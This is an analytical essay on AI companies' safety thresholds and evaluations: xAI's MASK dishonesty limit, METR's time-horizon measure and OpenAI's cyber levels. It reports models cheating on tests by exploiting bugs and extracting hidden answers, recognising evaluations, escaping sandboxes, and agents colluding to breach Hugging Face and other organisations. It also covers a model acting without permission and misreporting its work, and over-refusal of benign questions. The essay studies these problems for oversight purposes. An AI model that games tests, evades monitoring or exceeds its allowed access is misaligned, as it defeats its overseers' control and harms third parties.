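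However, a single answer does not give an attacker a weapon. If an attacker needed ten separate answers and had 20 independent attempts at each, the chance of getting all ten would be only about 1%. Repeated refusals might also alert the developer. So although the 64% figure shows that a limit that sounds strict for a single question can be weak against somebody who keeps asking, it is not an estimate of the risk of an attack.

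A criterion that only limits answers can also encourage excessive refusal. xAI's internal set included benign questions, but the criterion applied only to the restricted ones, so a model that refused everything would have passed. In xAI's later tests, Grok 4.6 refused all the dangerous biology and chemistry questions, but it also refused 90.7% of a set of non-malicious questions whose answers could be useful for work on biological weapons. Some of those refusals may be justified, but the criterion did not measure how much they hinder legitimate researchers.

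### Whether lying under pressure predicts loss of control

xAI used the MASK limit to manage the risk of losing control of a model. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, argued in AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, in which a powerful model pursues harmful goals of its own. In MASK, models mostly lie because the instructions push them towards a false statement. They put helpfulness ahead of honesty. The model he worries about most would behave well in tests and ordinary use so that people would trust it with more power, and a benchmark of this kind could not tell it from a model that was really safe. A model could also be honest and still have dangerous goals.

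xAI's own results partly support him. Adding an honesty instruction to Grok 4 Fast more than halved its dishonesty rate with reasoning on, and it is unlikely that the instruction changed any deeper goals the model had. The score seems to depend a good deal on how well a model follows its system prompt. That skill can be dangerous too. xAI reported that Grok 4.20 was more vulnerable to system prompts that encouraged misuse, as a side effect of following system prompts better. In that test its violation rate was 32%, twice Grok 4's. The change that may have improved the MASK score made the model less safe in another respect.

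MASK is still useful because people who supervise an AI agent depend on its reports, and a model that readily makes false statements under mild pressure is harder to supervise, whatever its motives. But a low dishonesty score would be poor evidence that people could keep control of the model.

Stein-Perlman also objected that a 50% limit was far too lenient, even if MASK measured the right thing. xAI never explained why lying on 49% of the questions was acceptable. He added that a lower limit would not solve the problem, because of Goodhart's law. A week after first publishing his criticism, he reported that xAI had not replied.

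### Models that recognise a test

The third difficulty he raised was that models can recognise tests like MASK. Few real visitors would ask the question about mammoths, for example. In both 2025 versions of the framework, xAI acknowledged that a model might behave differently if it could recognise a test environment.

Good evidence of this effect appeared in September 2025, a month after the August framework. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported trying to train models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information. The training cut the rate of covert actions for OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often showed that they suspected a test. They took fewer covert actions when the researchers increased this suspicion and more when the researchers reduced it. The researchers therefore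 could not rule out that some of the improvement came from models recognising the tests.

xAI later measured evaluation awareness in its own models, though not on MASK. For Grok 4.20 it ran an automated audit that put the model in detailed scenarios and looked for behaviour such as sabotage. xAI found that the model mentioned the possibility of a test in 9% of cases, about the same as the two earlier models it compared, and called this "low but non-negligible".

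Awareness at that level would not distort the results much by itself. The model acted against xAI's interests in 4% of the relevant scenarios. If it mentioned a test in 9% of those scenarios and behaved perfectly in all of them, the rate in the others would be 0.04 ÷ 0.91, or about 4.4%. Unstated suspicion, which xAI said it could not rule out, is a larger source of uncertainty. If the model silently suspected a test half the time and behaved perfectly whenever it did, the rate would be 8% in the scenarios it took to be real.

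Recognising the MASK test could raise or lower a model's dishonesty rate. The model may tell the truth because it realises its honesty is being tested, which lowers the rate, or it may treat the scenario as fiction and play along by making false statements, which raises it. MASK-Rectified removes the second effect by excusing obvious role-play, but the same behaviour could mislead real customers, because businesses often give models a persona and a model may treat that persona as fiction.

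### What replaced the numbers

The framework that took effect on June 30, 2026 contains neither criterion and does not mention MASK. xAI (2026) now applies non-numerical "acceptance criteria" to each risk, in language that partly follows the EU's Code of Practice. Before releasing a model, it considers how likely and severe the remaining harm is, reviews "risk tiers" and adds a safety margin. It also considers other evidence, such as attempts by human experts to get dangerous help, and how reliable the tests were. The final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

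In some ways this is an improvement. A good assessor would not treat 49% on MASK as safe and 51% as dangerous, and would give less weight to a test that models can recognise. The new text also requires xAI to find the risks acceptable before any release, and no longer lets expected benefits outweigh a bad result in that decision. But it does not define the risk tiers or the size of the margins. xAI promises to document its assessments, which is a weaker commitment than publishing them.

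The old numerical criteria were poor measures of risk, but outsiders could check whether xAI met them. Anyone who read the August 2025 framework and the Grok Code Fast 1 card could see that the model's 71.9% exceeded the 50% limit, without access to the model or the company's records. xAI released the model anyway, but critics could point to a specific failure and see how much weight the company gave to its own rule. A numerical threshold can be useful in this way even if it measures the wrong thing, provided that the developer also publishes the results.

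Readers of the newer model cards cannot make the same comparison. In the Grok 4.5 card, xAI calls the dishonesty rate "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". It also describes the model's knowledge of dangerous biology and chemistry as "sub-threshold", but gives no threshold. Grok 4.5 scored 65.5% on the Virology Capabilities Test, for which xAI's first draft had suggested a mark of 15%.

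## METR's time horizon as a measure of dangerous autonomy

A model that can work alone for a long time raises dangers that tests of knowledge or honesty do not cover. It might do AI research with little human direction, or it might copy itself to outside computers and keep running there, a scenario safety researchers call rogue replication. METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to measure the ability behind these dangers. AI companies have competed to beat one another's scores, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* If a regulator set a limit on the time horizon, the same companies would have a reason to prefer low scores.

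### How METR calculates the horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation now calculates it.

1. METR assembles more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can grade automatically.
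2. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours.
3. It gives the model software tools, adjusts the set-up on a small group of practice tasks, and then runs the model six times on each test task.
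4. It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.
5. It finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can keep running. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. A tester also can't create a long task by stringing together short ones. METR would treat a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

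The curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length. If H is the 50% horizon and t is the length of a task, the predicted chance of success p satisfies

p ÷ (1 − p) = (H ÷ t)^b,

where b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, both sides equal 1 and p is 50%. For p to be 80%, the left side must be 4, so t must be shorter than H by a factor of 4^(1/b).

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). These values imply that b was about 0.81, so doubling the length of a task cut GPT-5's odds of success by a factor of about 1.75. Because this slope is gentle, a modest increase in reliability requires much shorter tasks.

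The right level of reliability depends on the danger being assessed. An employer delegating work may need 80% or more, while an attacker who can easily try again may need only 10%. At 10%, the same curve gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 34 hours, although this extrapolates well beyond the longest tasks in the suite. The 50% level is therefore a convenient convention and not a natural boundary between safe and dangerous models.

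The 50% in a time horizon is an average across tasks of similar length, so a model's success rate on any one of them may be much higher or lower. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. It could therefore be completely reliable at a particular dangerous task of that length.

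### How evaluators use it

METR used the time horizon as part of its safety argument for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later OpenAI model. It estimated a 50% horizon of 162 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. METR had already concluded that further small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to pose risks through automated AI research or rogue replication. The new horizon fit the existing trend, and METR found no changes relevant to those risks in the model's design, its training incentives or what it could access. It therefore judged the model a low-risk incremental improvement.

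For this argument, the horizon only has to show that nothing surprising has happened, which is much easier than showing that a model is below a precise limit. Its weakness is that expected increases add up. If horizons double every four months, a year of unsurprising releases makes them eight times as long, and somebody has to decide when the original conclusion no longer holds.

The argument also depends on facts that the time horizon does not measure. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions. METR (2025) reported that the answers made it more confident that the measured abilities were not misleading. However, METR had to rely on OpenAI to answer accurately.

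### Three readings of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids to get a better result. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the tests it would later face. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

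METR normally marks such attempts as failures, but it also calculated the results with them excluded and with them counted as successes. The last column of the table applies a hypothetical rule that bars the release of any model with a 50% horizon above 24 hours.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Under a 24-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Passes |
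| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Fails |
| Success | More than 270 hours | Not given | Fails |

The model and its answers are the same in every row, so the scoring rule alone determines whether the model complies. The effect is so large because the rule can change the success rate on long tasks, where there is little other data, enough to move the whole curve. Suppose that in six attempts at a long task, a model succeeds honestly twice, fails honestly once and cheats three times. Its success rate is 2 in 6 (33%) if cheating counts as failure, 2 in 3 (67%) if the tester discards the cheating attempts, and 5 in 6 (83%) if cheating counts as success.

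Each rule has some merit. Counting cheating as failure is reasonable because a model that steals the answer has not shown that it can do the work. But the model may have been able to do the work honestly, so this rule can understate its ability. Discarding the attempts avoids guessing, but it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time human work. Counting cheating as success exaggerates ordinary engineering skill, but it gives credit for finding a way around a restriction, which is one of the skills that would make an autonomous model dangerous.

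METR's standard rule would also reward cheating if a regulator used it to enforce a limit. Of two equally skilled models, the one that cheated more would get the shorter horizon and pass more easily. METR believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so changing the wording might change whether a model passes.

An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, had the same problem as GPT-5.6 Sol. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, a news report partly written by AI, puts GPT-5.4's time horizon at 5.7 hours under the standard rule and 13 hours with exploits allowed.

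### A judgement without a reliable number

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities, which suggested that the model was not far beyond its best competitors.

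That inference is reasonable for a new model that follows the trend, but it offers less protection when a model departs from it, which is when evaluators most need a direct measurement. Part of the evidence also came from the company being assessed.

METR found some reassurance in the cheating because OpenAI had detected and reported fairly obvious misbehaviour, which suggested that it would also notice more serious problems. METR might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to hide their misbehaviour. METR had seen GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment, a sign of evaluation awareness. A low cheating rate would therefore be hard to interpret, and a limit on cheating would not solve the problem that cheating creates for measuring the time horizon.

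### Few long tasks and uncertain human times

METR's suite also has few tasks left that the best models can't do. In its January 2026 suite, Time Horizon 1.1, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 and changed or removed tasks that were confusing or easy to cheat on. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Auditors therefore could not use the suite to determine whether a model complied with the hypothetical 24-hour limit.

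METR had already run into this difficulty with Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon it estimated at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

With so little data at the top, small decisions in the analysis matter more. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a statistical adjustment that discourages extreme fits. METR (2026) reports that this cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. The correction could have moved an unchanged model from 28 hours to 22.4, bringing it within a 24-hour limit.

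The human times are uncertain too. For some tasks METR has no reliable times and uses experts' estimates or the time that somebody took to check the task. METR's method also ignores people who tried a task and failed, although their failures suggest that the task is harder than the successful times imply. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to account for these failures, which raised the horizons by 28–47%, enough to move a model from 20 hours to between 26 and 29. It also found that a consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

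How hard it is to increase a time horizon tenfold depends on the starting point. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. He found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

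### Software tasks as a stand-in for autonomy

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and an automatic grader, and real work often has neither. METR compares its contractors to new hires or freelancers who don't know the project, and says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can do eight hours of an experienced professional's work. When METR ran an agent on a few real software tasks, the agent's code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed human review.

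In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers or threaten humanity. He draws on METR's own list of ways its tasks are unrealistic. None involves other agents, few involve scarce resources and very few punish mistakes. These omissions matter a great deal for rogue replication, because a model trying to survive outside its developer's control would have to obtain money and computing power while people tried to stop it, and one mistake might expose it. But his conclusion goes too far for automated AI research, which consists partly of the kind of programming that METR tests.

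Companies' own records allow a partial check of METR's time horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October 2026 its agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and at 35% of those taking four to eight hours. They succeeded much more often at monitoring training runs (79%) than at writing code for the systems that run finished models (25%). On this work, agents did not reach 50% even on tasks of two to four hours, although METR's strictest estimate of the time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from June, was 11.3 hours.

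Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes a similar comparison at 80% reliability. It puts the horizon for real work at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, and calculates that extrapolations from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long. Some of the gap arises because METR timed contractors, and an expert who knows a project may work up to ten times as fast. Naam's benchmark figures are also extrapolations from another index, and he adjusted OpenAI's data for unclear or impossible tasks. But the gap is too large to treat an hour on the benchmark as equivalent to an hour of a company's research.

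### Why the trend is more reliable than the level

Many of these errors affect the trend less than the horizons. If METR's human times are all twice as long as they should be, every model's horizon is also twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time stays the same. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while the horizons changed much more. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, though, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest, and growth would look slower than it was. A rising rate of cheating could also distort the trend.

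The original study found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. More recent estimates are close to four months. For planning, even a poor measurement can then be useful. Suppose a developer wants new safeguards in place before models reach 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. The time left is

4 months × log₂(160 ÷ current horizon).

At that rate, the horizon would grow from Opus 4.6's estimated 12 hours to 160 hours in 15 months. It would take about 5 months from the upper end of the estimate's interval, 66 hours, and about 20 months from the lower end, 5 hours. The thirteenfold uncertainty about the horizon therefore only affects whether to start work immediately or fairly soon. This calculation assumes that the trend continues, and it doesn't show whether 160 hours is the right point to prepare for.

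### METR's newer measurements

METR has since tried measures that do not depend on the length of a task. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI system and human researchers achieve the same improvement. METR tested it on a public contest to train a small language model faster, where people spend roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six models had estimated horizons between $0 and $3,300. On this project, people were still the better value above those budgets, but the estimate of human cost is based partly on interviews with two contributors.

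For Claude Opus 5.5, in September, METR (2026) used five separate tasks to help judge whether AI was dramatically speeding up research at Anthropic. It stated that it had not designed the work to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. In November METR published a study of that speed-up based on 11 weeks inside the company, though Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026)

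That month, METR also updated the time horizon itself in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new suite includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but models did worse on work that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Such tasks are closer to the parts of research that people still direct, but scoring them depends on human opinion, which METR's automatic graders had largely kept out.

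## OpenAI's High and Critical levels and the security incidents of 2026

METR's time horizon is a number, but no value of it requires a developer to act. OpenAI's safety framework does set levels that require action, but it describes almost all of them in words. In 2026, OpenAI rated its models High for hacking ability and then, about seven months later, Critical. Between the two ratings, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers during a test.

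### What the two levels mean

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It is meant to prevent severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger of that size, and Critical if it creates a new one with no ready precedent. Of the six resulting thresholds, only Critical for self-improvement contains a number, which is five times the 2024 speed of progress, sustained for several months.

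| Cybersecurity | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack from only a general goal |
| Before outside release | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk |
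| During development | Security controls, and safeguards against a misaligned model in large-scale internal use | A halt until OpenAI has specified what would meet a Critical standard |

The boundary between High and Critical is not sharp. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* describes High as including models that can develop "working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems", which is already close to Critical. (A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.) The two levels differ mainly in how many systems the model can attack, how serious the flaws are and how much human help it needs.

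To decide whether a model has reached a level, OpenAI first runs automated tests with pass marks set in advance, which it calls indicative thresholds. The framework does not list these thresholds. If the results are unclear, OpenAI can also have experts try to draw dangerous help out of the model, or use outside evaluations. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or somebody he designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

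No outsider has a vote, so OpenAI's own staff matter a good deal. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained.

The framework also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. To do so, OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, judge that overall risk will not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the competitor.

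### From High to Critical

The first warning was a rapid rise in scores on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player hacks practice systems to find hidden text. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November. OpenAI then began planning as though each new model could reach High. As a precaution, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February 2026. Like Anthropic with Claude Opus 4, OpenAI applied stronger safeguards without proof that the model needed them.

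On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared Astra Critical, the first model to receive that designation.

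Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Chrome, all disclosed between June and August. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws in the process. In separate assessments led by experts, it built working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

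The unknown flaws are the most convincing evidence, because a model can't have memorised them. It is less clear whether the results meet the definition, which refers to "many" critical systems and no human intervention. The published evidence covers a handful of systems, and OpenAI did not explain how much the experts helped. In this case, a broad reading of "many" put Astra under stricter rules, but a company that wanted to avoid those rules could read the word more narrowly.

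### Whether OpenAI had to stop

Read literally, the framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. The April 2025 version gave example safeguards only for High. OpenAI wrote then that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it does not appear to have published an update before declaring Astra Critical.

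OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated August 18, reports that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold while smaller ones continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, four days before it declared Astra Critical.

OpenAI could argue that the new isolation and monitoring requirements it had set by then amounted to an internal Critical standard, and that the framework never obliged it to publish one. A critic could answer that the halt was supposed to prevent OpenAI from writing the standard when it already had a model that needed one. Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the standard and knowing when OpenAI adopted it.

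The designation changed how OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI began rolling out the model to a limited set of organisations on September 3. It reserved the model's most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might block legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

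OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more. In the company's tests of jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model past its safeguards), Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has other protections besides refusals, so the remaining 8.5% would not all lead to dangerous help. OpenAI's announcement gave no pass mark for this test. A 2025 commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had already objected that it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" under the High standard. Astra needed strong safeguards under the levels, but OpenAI could decide how strong.

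### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in an attack that lasted from July 11 to 13, 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI found on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible. METR's independent investigation in August found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

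Weeks before the July attack, METR had been somewhat reassured that OpenAI caught and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating. The attack considerably weakens that reassurance, because OpenAI took a week after it ended to trace it to its own agents.

OpenAI had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. In its published framework, it had also warned that models able to bypass monitoring or sandboxes (closed environments for running untrusted programs) could undermine its control of every other risk. However, it tied that warning to the ability to act alone for long periods, a "research category" with no threshold of its own.

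OpenAI's required security practices for High models included isolation. An auditor could have marked this requirement as met after confirming only that a sandbox existed, because the requirement did not include a test of how well the sandbox contained the model. OpenAI mentioned such tests only as examples of evidence it might collect.

The rules for internal use had a similar gap. The Preparedness Framework required safeguards against misalignment for High models in "large-scale internal deployment", but did not make clear whether a test with hundreds of agents counted as deployment. OpenAI later acknowledged that it had focused its monitoring on employees' use of models and on the main training runs, and had not monitored everything that used tools. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May, described cyber risk largely in terms of help for malicious actors, but no malicious actor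 was involved in July. On delayed detection, the Preparedness Framework suggested response-time targets for monitoring but gave no figure.

The test also created some of the danger. To measure a model's full ability, OpenAI's evaluators use a version that rarely refuses and give it the best available tools. OpenAI believes its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident. Even if that is right, it is little reassurance about capability tests, which depend on removing some of those safeguards. Better elicitation makes the score more trustworthy but the test more dangerous, so test safety needs to improve along with elicitation.

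### Incidents at other developers

Anthropic made a similar disclosure on July 30. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model broke into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations that went back to April. Anthropic's thresholds for weapons and AI research depend on what a model can do, so they would not have revealed that a test environment was connected to real systems by mistake. An engineer could have found the connection by checking the network before the test began, and a similar check could have found that bioweapon filters were missing from Anthropic's contractor chats.

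ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a wave of admissions after the Hugging Face attack, including one about the hacking of an Australian government website. In November, California sued OpenAI, and Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has yet tested that allegation.

These cases do not prove that capability thresholds work or that they fail. GPT-5.6 Sol's High rating fits with the idea that such models can do serious damage, but nobody ran hundreds of lower-rated agents under the same conditions for comparison. The harm was also far below the level that OpenAI's framework aims to prevent.

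Incident counts are also hard to interpret because they depend on how hard a company looks for incidents. Suppose the true number falls from 40 one year to 20 the next, while the share the company detects rises from 25% to 75%. The reported number would rise from 10 to 15 even though the models had become safer. Legal duties to report incidents may make disclosure more consistent, but companies can't report incidents that nobody noticed.

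### Two tests of Astra's restraint

After the attack, OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the original evaluation and added decoys to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the decoys in 56% of tests. Astra never did, and OpenAI called it "our most aligned model to date".

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, got a very different result. With OpenAI's cyber classifiers off, a pre-release version of Astra completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs, without being asked to. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

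The two tests rank the models in opposite orders. This may be partly because OpenAI counted attempts and the institute counted completed attacks. If two models are equally willing to attack, the more skilled one will succeed more often and look worse in the institute's test. But Astra must have attempted the attacks it completed, so its perfect result on OpenAI's decoys did not carry over to a new setting.

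### Faster detection and another escape

By August 18, OpenAI had extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Such a large overhead gives developers a reason to want the same requirement for their competitors.

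OpenAI then replayed records of the July attack through the new system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The engineers knew about the attack when they built the system, so the replay is a weaker test than a new incident would be.

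On September 20, a model in training got through a gap in the network restrictions and reached the internet. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Isolation had failed again, less than three weeks after OpenAI declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release, but this time detection took minutes instead of days. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It also built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

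According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had decided by November to train frontier models without live internet access and to require a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and again before public release. It now monitors all internal deployments that use tools. These rules address the July gaps much more directly than a new capability level would have.

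### Safety cases

On September 28, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents, ideally safety cases, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use safety cases.

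Unlike a checklist, a safety case has to connect each piece of evidence to the danger. For example, a safety case might claim that people would stop escaped agents before they did any damage. Judging by OpenAI's figures for July, it would take 30 minutes to raise an alert, up to 30 more for staff to assess it and 35 seconds to stop the model, or about an hour in total. The July agents needed more than 30 hours to get from their sandbox into Hugging Face, so the claim would have held by a wide margin. If a later model needed only 45 minutes, the claim would fail, even though every item on a monitoring checklist would still be met. Working through the safety case shows that the time a model needs to do this has to be monitored.

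OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" because new abilities emerge in ways that are hard to predict. For now, its guidelines are closer to a list of good practices. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines say developers should avoid rewarding cheating during training, have their strongest models attack the sandboxes to find weaknesses, keep records that agents can't alter, and pause a run automatically when a serious alert goes off. Developers should also measure how often models recognise tests, known as evaluation awareness, and set levels of it that would block further progress.

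The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or public use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which draws on the practice of older industries, describes a safety case as an argument that covers a system from development until after deployment. OpenAI has reason to begin with training, because the September escape happened there, but a safety case for one stage can't show that the model will be safe in the next.

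A safety case also depends on the candour of its authors, who usually work for the company that wants to proceed. David Robinson, who led work on OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned in October. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Robinson's argument that people should look beyond specific rules and laws to the companies' culture. Mowshowitz agrees that determined people can always get around rules, but he still wants the rules. Outside assessors, whom OpenAI began to admit in November, could check some of the evidence themselves.

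### The release that OpenAI cancelled

Within the same week, OpenAI applied an internal standard to its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and cancelled its planned October release because it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two kinds of alignment test. The model was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave these reasons to the Wall Street Journal, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

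Neither failing corresponds to a High or Critical threshold, because those thresholds cover dangerous abilities and the failings were in the model's behaviour. OpenAI held the model back even though it had no public limit comparable to the one on dishonesty that xAI exceeded when it released Grok Code Fast 1. An unpublished standard can clearly restrain a developer that takes it seriously. But outsiders can't tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of the standard, or whether OpenAI would apply it to a model it needed more urgently.

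OpenAI also gave up fairly little by making this decision. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and OpenAI hoped to reuse the same base model for further training. Sam Altman, the chief executive, described the cancellation as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. Safety and product quality were both reasons to cancel, so the case doesn't show what OpenAI would do if a misaligned model were also very popular.

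### A proposed limit based on prediction

On November 30, OpenAI proposed limits for the whole industry on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each threshold, and the first threshold would concern whether they could still monitor their models reliably, as Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports. OpenAI suggested that the thresholds rest partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next token probability p₁, then p₂ and so on for N tokens, its perplexity is

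exp[−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N].

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and lower perplexity means better prediction. Perplexity changes more smoothly than a benchmark score, and it doesn't reach a ceiling as a benchmark score does when a model answers every question correctly.

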